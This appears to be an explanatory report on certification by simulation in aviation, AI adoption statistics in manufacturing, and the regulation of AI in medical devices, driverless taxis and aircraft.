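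Participants are due to present their results in January 2027. The results will not settle what level of confidence is enough, because the organisers left that to later discussion with the regulators. In *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (Schaefer, Brekemeyer and colleagues, 2024), some of the same people had already written that wider certification by analysis would be possible between 2040 and 2050 if the industry overcame the obstacles, which include attitudes as well as tools, data and established procedures.

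Regulators also have to judge software they did not write. Willem Doeland, an EASA specialist in structures and materials, told Button that the agency lacks the knowledge to vet every tool and the resources to acquire it. EASA has therefore pressed software developers to set their own quality standards. Doeland worries more about programs that only one manufacturer uses, because fewer users are likely to notice their faults.

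Some of the procedural delay may shrink sooner. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to Part 25 that would reduce the need for equivalent safety findings, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (2026). The changes could reduce paperwork on familiar cases, but they would not provide an error margin for unfamiliar ones.

### The argument for caution

A test can reveal a problem that nobody thought to model. Boeing designed the 787 digitally, but a later structural test showed that the aircraft's wing joint needed reinforcing. Tests of the 777X's engine exposed a seal that wore out too soon. A more accurate calculation of the loads would not have helped if the engineers had modelled the wrong kind of failure.

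Alonso wants simulations to show that an aircraft will meet its safety threshold 99.9999% to 99.99999% of the time. Demonstrating the lower figure with 95% confidence would take about 3 million trials without a failure (3 divided by the permitted failure rate of one in a million). No flight test programme comes close to that, so existing certificates do not rest on that kind of proof either. Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the present process contains many unquantified uncertainties, but they trust it because decades of service have shown that it produces safe aircraft. That record is good evidence for the whole system of tests, safety factors and inspections, but it does not show which test a regulator could safely drop.

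In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test in New Mexico, killing all four people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Gulfstream had not checked its target take-off speed with a simulation or a physics-based analysis, which could have shown that the speed was unachievable. The crash supports simulating a dangerous test before flying it, but it is weaker support for skipping the test, because take-off near the stall is one of the conditions that CFD predicts worst. Simulation could also cover combinations of failures that are too dangerous to test in flight.

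Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, told Button that analysis might eventually replace half of the flight test conditions. If that cut the flight programme in half, it would save six to nine months. At Kraft's estimate of $1 million to $3 million a day for a large programme, the saving would be roughly $180 million to $800 million. The actual saving would probably be much lower, because the aircraft would still have to fly the most difficult conditions, and manufacturers can test several things on one flight.

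### Nuclear plants and medical devices

The nuclear industry already commonly certifies by analysis because testing is so risky and expensive, according to Bekemeyer and colleagues. The study they cite is about nuclear weapons, but the reason also applies to power stations. An operator cannot cause a severe accident in a working reactor to test its safety systems, so engineers can test components and small-scale models but must calculate how the whole plant would behave. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can usually ask for a full-scale test. The nuclear example therefore shows that regulators will rely on calculation when they have little choice, not that the calculations are more accurate than those for aircraft.

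For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on the credibility of simulations in December 2021 and a final version in November 2023. The FDA asks manufacturers to define the question they will use the model to answer and to judge the risk of relying on it. That risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model relative to other evidence, and on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation used only to pick the worst-case implant size for a laboratory test needs less supporting evidence than one that replaces the test.

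The FAA applies a similar principle to aircraft structures, where the amount of testing depends partly on the consequences of a failure. The FDA's framework covers many kinds of simulation, while aviation regulators have written much of their detailed guidance for particular cases, such as seats and antenna fairings. A medical device maker can therefore use the framework for a new kind of model, but it still has to produce the evidence.

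## AI in factories and engineering offices since 2017

In February 2026 about one American manufacturer in seven used AI for any purpose. A few months later, nearly half of American manufacturing workers said they used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code) in their jobs. Both figures can be right, because the first counts firms and the second counts workers. Economists who studied about 28,500 American plants found that AI lowered productivity at first. Early adopters that survived then grew faster, but the gain was small compared with the loss.

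### What the AI does

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to add AI questions to its 2021 survey of how plants are managed. They defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Plant managers reported whether they used it in six functions: production scheduling, quality control, safety and environmental compliance, equipment maintenance, logistics and sales forecasting. The managers also reported their use of particular technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots.

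In quality control, a camera photographs each finished part, and a program trained on earlier photographs picks out the defects. Training is expensive, but checking each part costs little, so the system suits a factory that mass-produces the same part. A workshop that makes one-off parts rarely has enough examples to train on.

Other systems adjust a production line as it runs. They try slightly different settings on successive units and keep those that work best. Some trial settings are worse than the old ones, so the line may lose output before it improves.

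None of the six functions is product design, and the survey came before the language models released since late 2022. These models could matter to design offices because engineers can express much of their CAD and CAE work as text. Many CAD programs can build a part from a script, and a finite element program can read the shape, materials and loads from an input file. A language model can draft either from a description in plain words. That would save some of the manual preparation, which Spalart and Venkatakrishnan found often took more effort than solving the equations. A surrogate instead saves time on solving them.

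Simulation results are harder to check than drawings. An engineer can see on the screen that a hole is in the wrong place, but a finite element program will accept a load of the wrong size and return a stress that looks reasonable. Someone who understands the part therefore has to review the input as well as the answer.

Economists have measured gains from AI mainly in narrow tasks such as writing software and answering customers' questions. McElheran and colleagues say evidence is scarce outside tasks that are self-contained and rich in data. Designing a product usually involves several departments, as it did in Boeing's design/build teams, so a gain on one task may not shorten the project.

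The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives some indication of technical use. Among businesses whose employees used generative AI, most used it for writing and editing. Employees used it for coding at 34% of such businesses in the information sector and 24% in professional and technical services, which includes engineering firms. The figures do not separate CAD scripts from other code.

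### How many manufacturers use AI

The answer depends heavily on the question. The table gives American figures for manufacturing only.

| Date | Unit | What counted as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Plants | Any AI in the listed functions or technologies | 22.8% |
| 2021 | Plants | Any of the listed AI technologies | 12.6% |
| September 2023 | Firms | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | 1.8% |
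| Autumn 2025 | Firms | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | 4.7% |
| Late 2025 | Firms | Any business function, past two weeks | 12.2% |
| February 2026 | Firms | Any business function, past two weeks | 13.9% |
| Spring 2026 | Workers | Generative AI for their job | 47.7% |

The figures for firms come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no. The Bureau then changed the question to "in any of its business functions". Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the manufacturing rate was 7.5 points, or 159%, higher under the new wording. That implies a rate of about 4.7% under the old wording and 12.2% under the new.

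*AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* (Kronenberg, 2026), published by a company that sells software to manufacturers, combines the series from before and after the wording change. Its adoption rate rises by 12.1 percentage points between September 2023 and February 2026, but more than 60% of that rise came with the new wording. On the old wording alone, use grew about 2.6 times in two years, from a very low base.

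The wording of the questions only partly explains why the 2021 survey found more AI than the Bureau found two years later. In 2021 managers went through a list, which may have reminded them of AI inside a maintenance or forecasting program. The later survey had one general question about the past two weeks. The 2021 survey also counted plants, so a company with ten plants could appear ten times, but only once in the later survey.

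The two surveys also had different response rates. The 2021 survey was compulsory, and 68% of plants responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10% responded to the later survey during the months when the Bureau asked its most detailed AI questions. If firms interested in AI were more likely to reply, the true rate of AI use is lower than the survey found.

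Larger firms use AI more. Kronenberg puts the rate at 28.8% among large manufacturers, 2.3 times the rate among small ones (implying about 12.5%). Across all American industries, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms used AI in early May 2026, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 employees and 37% of those with 250 or more.

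AI adoption has been slower than firms expected. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, found that in November 2025 manufacturers expected their AI adoption rate to rise by 5 to 6 percentage points in six months. By February, about halfway through, it had risen by less than 2 points. Firms in all industries expected a rise of about 4 points from 17.3%, but by early May the rate had risen by 2.5 points.

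European and Canadian figures are higher than the American manufacturing rate, but most cover all industries. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). The average would be lower if it included smaller firms. In Germany the rate was 23% among firms with 10 to 49 employees and 57% among larger ones (*Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption*, 2026).

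Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*, a secondary source, quotes a Eurostat figure of 17.3% for manufacturers alone. It dates the figure to 2024, which would put manufacturers above that year's average for all industries. If the figure is really for 2025, they were below the average.

Statistics Canada asks businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months. The question is much like the old American one, apart from the 12-month period. The share answering yes rose from 6.1% in the second quarter of 2024 to 12.2% a year later (Statistics Canada, *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada*, 2025) and 19.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (Statistics Canada, *Business Conditions*, 2026). The wording changed little enough for the threefold rise to be real growth, although a firm that tried AI once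 and gave it up within the year still counts as a user.

### Why workers report more use than firms

The worker figure comes from a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that 47.7% of manufacturing workers used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026. The quarterly figures are noisy. The reported rate fell from 35% to 25% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, which is unlikely to be a real drop. It has mostly risen since.

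Firm size explains part of the difference. In Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. A survey that counts each firm once is mostly a survey of very small businesses. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

Firm size cannot fully explain why a larger share of workers than of firms use AI in manufacturing. Even among large manufacturers, only 28.8% said they used AI, so the 47.7% of workers who used it could hardly all be at firms that reported using it. Some employees must be using chatbots that their firm has not formally adopted or that the person filling in the form does not know about. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it as a business. People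 who answer online surveys may also be more comfortable with new software than other workers.

Allen describes a third survey, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questioned senior executives. Their answers imply that 78% of the workforce works at firms that use AI. Executives probably know more than other respondents about what their firms have bought, but they may also feel pressure to say their firm is keeping up.

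The worker survey is the least useful of the three for measuring the spread of AI through production, because an accountant at a valve factory who uses a chatbot to reword an email counts as a manufacturing worker using AI, just like an engineer who uses one every day to prepare simulations.

### An early loss of productivity

McElheran and colleagues matched the 2021 survey to census records of each plant's output, labour and capital. The average plant had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. The researchers combined the answers on AI into an index and compared the productivity of plants one standard deviation apart on it. They also used a second data set, covering about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, to compare each firm with itself over time.

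Before any adjustment, plants that used one standard deviation more AI had about 10% more value added. But these plants were larger, and the difference disappeared once the economists adjusted for size and industry. When they also adjusted for management, age and capital, the plants that used more AI were slightly less productive. The table shows this result beside those from the two other methods.

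| Comparison | Change in productivity per standard deviation of AI use |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | 1.9% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having AI expertise | 44% lower |

The first two methods may understate the loss if well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI, the problem that McGuckin and colleagues met with earlier technologies. The third tries to avoid it with an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how much AI a plant uses but has no other effect on its productivity. The economists used the survey's question about obstacles. About 12% of managers said that a lack of AI expertise had prevented or delayed its use. Plants whose managers did not say so scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their value added per worker was lower by 0.064 in logarithms, or about 6%. If AI caused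 that whole difference, the effect of one standard deviation is:

−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

This is a 54% fall in value added per worker, or 44% after allowing for capital. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 65% for the 44% figure.

The estimate is so large because it is a modest productivity gap divided by a very small difference in AI use. If half of the 6% gap had some other cause, the estimated loss per worker would be 32% instead of 54%. There could easily be another cause, since a manager who cites a lack of expertise has probably thought about using AI, and may run a better plant than one who has never considered it.

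The economists tested for this among workshops making varied small batches and among firms with a single plant. In both groups, the expertise did not lead to more AI use, so it should not have affected productivity either. The productivity differences they found were close to zero, which supports the method. But the margins of error were wide enough to include a 6% gap, so the test does not rule out the other explanation.

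The 44% also applies only to plants that would not have used AI without the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were less digitised than average and less likely to be on the same site as the firm's headquarters. The 1% to 2% figure is a better guide to an ordinary adopter.

### Who recovered, and when

The economists then followed firms that had used AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021. Over those four years, firms that used one standard deviation more AI had 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%.

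This fits the rising part of a productivity J-curve, but the rise is small. The 0.3% gain is less than a fifth of the 1.9% loss between 2012 and 2017, although the two figures measure productivity differently. The data do not show whether or when the average adopter recovered to where it would have been without AI. The economists did not know what year each firm adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022. The growth figures leave out firms that closed, which probably makes AI look better than it was.

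Young firms did much better. The estimates for 2012 to 2017 give this effect of one standard deviation more AI on the logarithm of value added:

effect = 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age of firm)

It is positive for firms younger than about 13 years, about −2% at 25 years and −4% at 50. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets also lost less than others.

McElheran and colleagues' explanation is that older plants gave up working practices that AI did not replace. At a car plant that other researchers studied, workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to change the process. In the 2021 survey, older plants that used more AI were less likely to review performance figures with shop-floor staff, and fewer of their workers knew the production targets.

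The December 2025 version of the study attributes roughly half of the older plants' loss to dropping such practices, by dividing a 32% loss by the total loss of 68%. Percentage losses compound, so the calculation should use logarithms, which gives about 35%, close to the one-third in McElheran and colleagues' April draft. Both shares depend on the same instrumental variable as the 44%.

Other results from that method show that plants using more AI reorganised. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people in the short term. Extra stock protects a factory against stoppages while it learns to run a new process, but holding that stock costs money. The valve makers that Bartel and colleagues studied had a simpler change to make, since a new CNC machine did a familiar job faster. That may be why their gains appeared within five years.

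### What holds firms back

Cost was the most common obstacle in 2021.

| Obstacle to using AI | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43.2% |
| No applications or business case | 28.4% |
| Lack of expertise | 12.3% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9.4% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 1.0% |

The low figure for regulation comes from questions about running a plant, where a manager can usually change the maintenance schedule without anyone's approval. It is weak evidence of how regulation affects putting AI into a product that needs approval.

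In the Census Bureau's newer survey, North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI most often said that it did not apply to them. The second most common reason was not knowing what AI could do, and businesses gave both reasons more often than cost. The two surveys covered different groups, since the newer one spans all industries and put this question only to businesses with no plans to use AI. Chatbots have also made it much cheaper to start using AI.

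Inaccessible data was a more common problem than missing data. In 2021, 91% of plants stored at least some information digitally and 65% used predictive analytics (statistical forecasts from past data). McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that AI use was correlated with cloud computing and predictive analytics, but not with older computer systems on the plant's own premises. A plant may have years of maintenance records on a server that no AI program can read without extra work. Airbus had a similar problem when its sites' design systems could not exchange full models.

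Kronenberg's report suggests that sales are slow because of old machinery, tighter compliance rules and the time needed to train staff. These explanations come from a vendor, and the Census data behind the report do not test them. The report also cites a figure from the survey itself, which found that the share of manufacturers that did not know whether they would use AI rose from 9.2% to 14.4%.

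Few businesses that adopted AI have changed how they work. Most North Carolina businesses that used AI had made no operational changes to support it. Those that did make changes mainly developed new workflows or trained existing staff. In 1991 Liker and colleagues also found little change in how companies worked after they bought CAD.

### AI and CAD at the same age

Vendors began selling CAD systems in 1969, but AI has no clear starting date. For industrial AI, one choice is 2012, a year in which McElheran and colleagues assume almost no manufacturer used it. For language models, one choice is late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

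| Years since the start | CAD | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost no plants (1972) | 13.9% of manufacturers, using AI of any kind (2026, counting from 2022) |
| 9 | Below 4% of plants (1978) | 22.8% of plants (2021, counting from 2012) |
| 14 | 4% of plants (1983) | 13.9% of manufacturers (2026, counting from 2012) |
| 19 | 39% of plants (1988) | Not yet reached |

AI was well ahead of CAD at each age in the table, but the lead depends on the survey question and the start date. By the Census Bureau's original question, only 4.7% of manufacturers used AI in autumn 2025. If AI's start date is 2012, that is its level after 13 years, about the same as CAD's 4% after 14. The CAD figures cover only metalworking and related industries, where CAD was most useful, so a comparison across all manufacturing would favour AI more.

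Where AI is ahead, price explains much of the lead. A CAD station cost about $150,000 in 1972 and the buyer needed room for it, whereas a manufacturer can try a chatbot on computers it already owns. The cheaper CAD systems of the 1980s are therefore a fairer comparison. CAD adoption rose from under 5% of American engineering firms in 1980 to 39% of metalworking plants in 1988. AI has not yet matched that climb in factories, where its use rose about 3 percentage points in two years on a Census Bureau question whose wording did not change. Robots have spread much more slowly than either CAD or AI. According to Goldschlag, only 12% of American manufacturing plants had them in 2021, sixty years after the first installation.

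AI and CAD look more alike in depth of use. Across all plants in 2021, AI covered about 8% of production, or roughly a third at the plants that used any. This estimate is imprecise because managers answered in broad bands such as "up to 50%". In the newer survey, 57% of American firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and production was among the least likely. At first, CAD was also used mainly in the office. In 1993, 24 years after vendors began selling it, fewer than half of the plants with CAD used its output to control machines.

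Individual workers use AI less intensively than designers used CAD. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. At the aerospace company Harris studied, the 250 heaviest users spent about 28 hours a week on CAD in 1987. These users drew for a living, so the closest comparison would be the hours that design engineers now spend with AI, which the official surveys do not measure.

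## AI in regulated products: aircraft, medical devices and driverless cars

Plant managers rarely named regulation as an obstacle to using AI, but a company that puts AI into a scanner, a taxi or an aircraft usually needs permission to sell or operate the product. In medical imaging, the American regulator has authorised AI devices much faster than hospitals have adopted them. Driverless taxis needed about a decade of technical work before anyone could offer them to the public. Aviation regulators are still working out what evidence they would accept about a neural network.

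| Product | Early working version | Approval or public launch | Use in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that helps read medical images | 1990s | 1998, for a mammography aid | 55% of American hospitals |
| Driverless taxi | 2015, first passenger alone on a public road | 2020, open to the public in Phoenix | More than 500,000 rides a week |
| Airliner landing by camera | 2020 | First European proposal for general AI rules in 2025 | Test flights |

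### Authorised medical devices

The FDA keeps a public list of medical devices that contain AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the list between September 1995 and June 2026, only 42 of them from before 2016. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025, growing about 35% a year, or doubling every 2.3 years. Radiology accounts for three-quarters of the total.

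The list has more entries than products, because a new version of a device often gets its own entry. Alshahrani reduced the 1,614 entries to 1,195 different devices. About a quarter of the entries are for scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in, for example to reduce image noise, so a hospital may acquire AI by replacing an old scanner. Counts for recent months tend to be low, since the FDA adds some devices late. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, copied the list on the last day of 2025 and found 331 authorisations for that year, four fewer than Alshahrani found later.

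Manufacturers got 96.2% of the authorisations through a route called 510(k), in which they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo route, and a high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports median review times of 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval. These times exclude the months or years that a manufacturer spends collecting evidence before it applies.

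One De Novo decision can open the way for many similar products. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that looks for a blocked artery in a brain scan and alerts the stroke team. By June 2026 it had cleared 85 more devices of the same type, from 27 groups of manufacturers.

Aviation regulators also require less evidence when a design resembles an approved one, but the original aircraft has undergone full-scale tests. The first device in a 510(k) chain may have had much less testing, and Alshahrani cites research showing that many AI devices trace their chains back to devices without AI. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a search for trials of 1,357 authorised devices. The researchers found registered prospective trials for 34 of them, and only three devices that had been tested for effects on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.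 Manufacturers may have given the FDA other evidence that is not public, but hospitals deciding whether to buy a device cannot see it.

### How much hospitals use them

In mid-2022, 44% of 491 hospitals surveyed were using AI for medical imaging, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). Only about a quarter said they used products that the FDA had cleared, partly because many did not give the regulatory status of their software. Of the hospitals that used cleared products, 82% had just one or two.

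*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images, based on a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. That is 11 percentage points higher than in the earlier survey, but the comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions of different samples. Over roughly the same three years, the number of authorisations on the FDA's list more than doubled, from 637 at the end of 2022 to 1,433 at the end of 2025. Most of the new devices evidently went to hospitals that already had some, or to very few hospitals.

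Insurance claims give some idea of how much doctors use AI. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the records of 16 million American adults with commercial insurance. Doctors billed for 335 AI services in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023. Over those six years, about one patient in 1,900 received an AI service.

One heart test made up three-quarters of these services. It estimates how far a narrowed artery reduces blood pressure, which doctors otherwise measure by threading a wire into the artery. The best-known version uses AI to trace the arteries in a CT scan and then CFD to calculate blood flow through them. The most widely billed medical AI is therefore partly a simulation that replaces a physical test.

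Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that the same heart test accounted for 35,845 of the 39,535 AI services that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, paid for between 2018 and 2023. Radiologists billed Medicare for 1,507 AI services in 2018 and 53,586 in 2023, and Medicare paid for 28% of them in the first year and 32% in the last. These claims leave out the AI inside scanners and software that hospitals pay for by subscription, so the real use of AI in radiology is higher, perhaps much higher.

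Hospitals in the Pew survey most often named high cost and the need for a return on investment as barriers. Earlier software shows how much payment can matter. Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection in mammograms in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared a large sample of readings with and without it and found no improvement in accuracy. Insurers now have good reason to ask for evidence before they pay, but the manufacturers of most authorised devices have published little.

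For image-reading software, the delay has come mainly from buyers, who are waiting partly because they want more evidence. Hospitals could produce some of it themselves, but only 26% of those using FDA-cleared tools in 2022 had tested every tool on images from their own patients.

### Software that needs no authorisation

Generative AI has spread through hospitals much faster. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% in 2024, when another 25% said they planned to start within a year. The most common use, found in 73% of hospitals, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes.

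Software that only writes up notes generally does not count as a medical device, so hospitals can buy it without waiting for FDA authorisation. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA has published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of such devices and monitor them after sale.

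Regulation may not fully explain the difference in speed, because note-writing software has other advantages. It saves doctors' time in every consultation, and a doctor can correct a wrong sentence before signing the note. It also needs less connection to the hospital's existing records than software that predicts a patient's risk. Hospitals were slow to take up image-reading software even though it has been legal to sell since 1998.

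The FDA's rules may matter more for the next step, a generative program that makes a diagnosis. Such a program can answer an almost unlimited range of questions, so there may be no earlier device similar enough to compare it with. The manufacturer would then have to use one of the slower routes and agree with the FDA on which questions to test.

### Driverless taxis

Google began its driverless car project, now Waymo, in 2009. A passenger rode alone in one of its cars on public roads in Austin in 2015, and in 2020 the company began offering the public rides without safety drivers in Phoenix. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

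Regulation explains little of the eleven years Waymo took to launch in Phoenix. As with crash safety, no federal agency has to approve driving software before it goes on the road. States decide who may operate, and Arizona required little. Waymo needed the time to make the software good enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. Reluctance among riders does not seem to have held the service back since, though it still covers a limited number of cities.

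Fortune also reports Waymo's own safety comparison, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. A difference that large over that many miles is very unlikely to be chance, but Waymo chose the method and the human benchmark.

It is not enough to settle the question for deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be:

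3 / 270 million ≈ 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles

That is barely below the national figure, which includes fast rural roads where Waymo does not operate. The whole record of 270 million miles is also small compared with the traffic that driverless cars might one day replace, since Americans drive that far in about 45 minutes.

### The freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its mileage comes from city streets. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV had found "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol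 vehicles that were holding back traffic.

The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), though Potter counts 15 areas in all. Waymo told Fortune that the incidents caused no collisions, and its cars kept running on city streets.

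It was the second halt that year. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken corrective steps (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The new restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

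The ban does not contradict the crash comparison, because an average over 270 million miles is very little evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a closed lane with workers in it, where the layout may change overnight and the workers are unprotected. The FAA applies the same principle to seat models. Waymo needs evidence from freeway construction zones, and it can collect that only slowly on public roads, because such zones are uncommon and failures in them are dangerous. It can stage closures on a test track or simulate them, but then it has to show that they resemble real ones.

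Driverless cars that run the same software also share its faults. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may still read it correctly, but every Waymo car with that software may make the same mistake. A regulator therefore has reason to restrict a whole fleet after four incidents. A software correction can also reach every car at once, though the one Waymo made after May did not solve the problem.

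Such a restriction can harm a business. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service about a year later. Waymo's business is much larger than Cruise's was, and mostly away from freeways, so the present ban is more likely to slow the company's growth than to shut it down.

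### Why aviation software rules do not fit neural networks

Aircraft makers usually certify software under the DO-178C standard, which both the FAA and EASA accept. Engineers write down what the software must do and break this into detailed requirements. They then link every piece of code to a requirement, and every requirement to a test. If a failure could destroy the aircraft, they must also show that the tests exercised every decision in the code, and that each condition in a decision can change its result on its own.

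A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image has short code, mostly multiplication and addition. Its behaviour depends on perhaps millions of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Testing every line of code proves little, because almost any picture runs nearly all of it. The network could pass that check with a handful of images and still miss a runway in low sun. Engineers would also struggle to write the requirement, since nobody can list every way a runway may look.

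Certifiers could rely on statistics. If a network may miss the runway on no more than one approach in 100,000, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 independent approaches without a miss (3 divided by the permitted rate) to show this with 95% confidence. Successive images from one approach are too alike to count separately. For failures that would destroy the aircraft, regulators usually expect a rate of no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this the same way would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is several decades of flying by all the world's airliners.

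In 2020 Airbus finished a trial in which an A350 used cameras and image recognition to taxi, take off and land automatically. The aircraft made more than 500 flights, about 450 of them to collect video. Six flights tested the automatic system, with five take-offs and landings each, for a total of 30 landings. A simulator could supply the other 299,970 landings needed to reach 300,000, but engineers would first have to show that the network responds to simulated pictures as it does to real ones, which is the same validation problem that certification by analysis faces.

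Designers can avoid part of the difficulty by giving the network less authority. For example, a conventional program can check the network's position estimate against satellite navigation and reject it if they disagree, or the network can advise a pilot who makes the decision. The manufacturer then has to prove less about the network and more about the check or the pilot. This helps most where failures are easy to notice.

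Airlines may also be in no hurry, because airliners have landed automatically since the 1960s by following radio beams from the airport, using equipment that regulators understand well. A camera system would be most useful at airports that lack those beams.

### What the FAA and EASA plan to allow

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, whose training ends before approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Learned AI is easier to fit into the existing approval process because the network in service is the one engineers tested. The FAA plans to proceed in steps, first gaining experience from lower-risk uses.

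EASA has gone further towards making rules. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI and opened it for three months of comments, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported. The proposal covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, for example by pointing out a possible runway, and Level 2 AI, which works with a person as a team. It applies to systems trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later, and planned a second proposal for 2026 that would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

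EASA has also released draft guidance on Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The guidance is exploratory and several steps short of a rule that would let a manufacturer certify an airliner without a pilot.

EASA's first proposal came more than five years after Airbus's trial. Faster rulemaking alone would not have closed that gap, because a rule has to specify what evidence is enough, and engineers had no agreed way to measure how reliable a network is on images unlike its training images. EASA has also chosen to write one general framework first. Manufacturers will be able to use it for many functions, but they may wait longer for the first approval than they would have under guidance for a single function, such as the FAA's guidance for seats.

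### Dates in the EU's AI Act

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems include risk management, control of training data and human oversight. The EU postponed these requirements in June 2026, when Parliament adopted the change and the Council, which represents the member governments, then gave its final approval (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates.

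| Requirements | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | August 2026, in force |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

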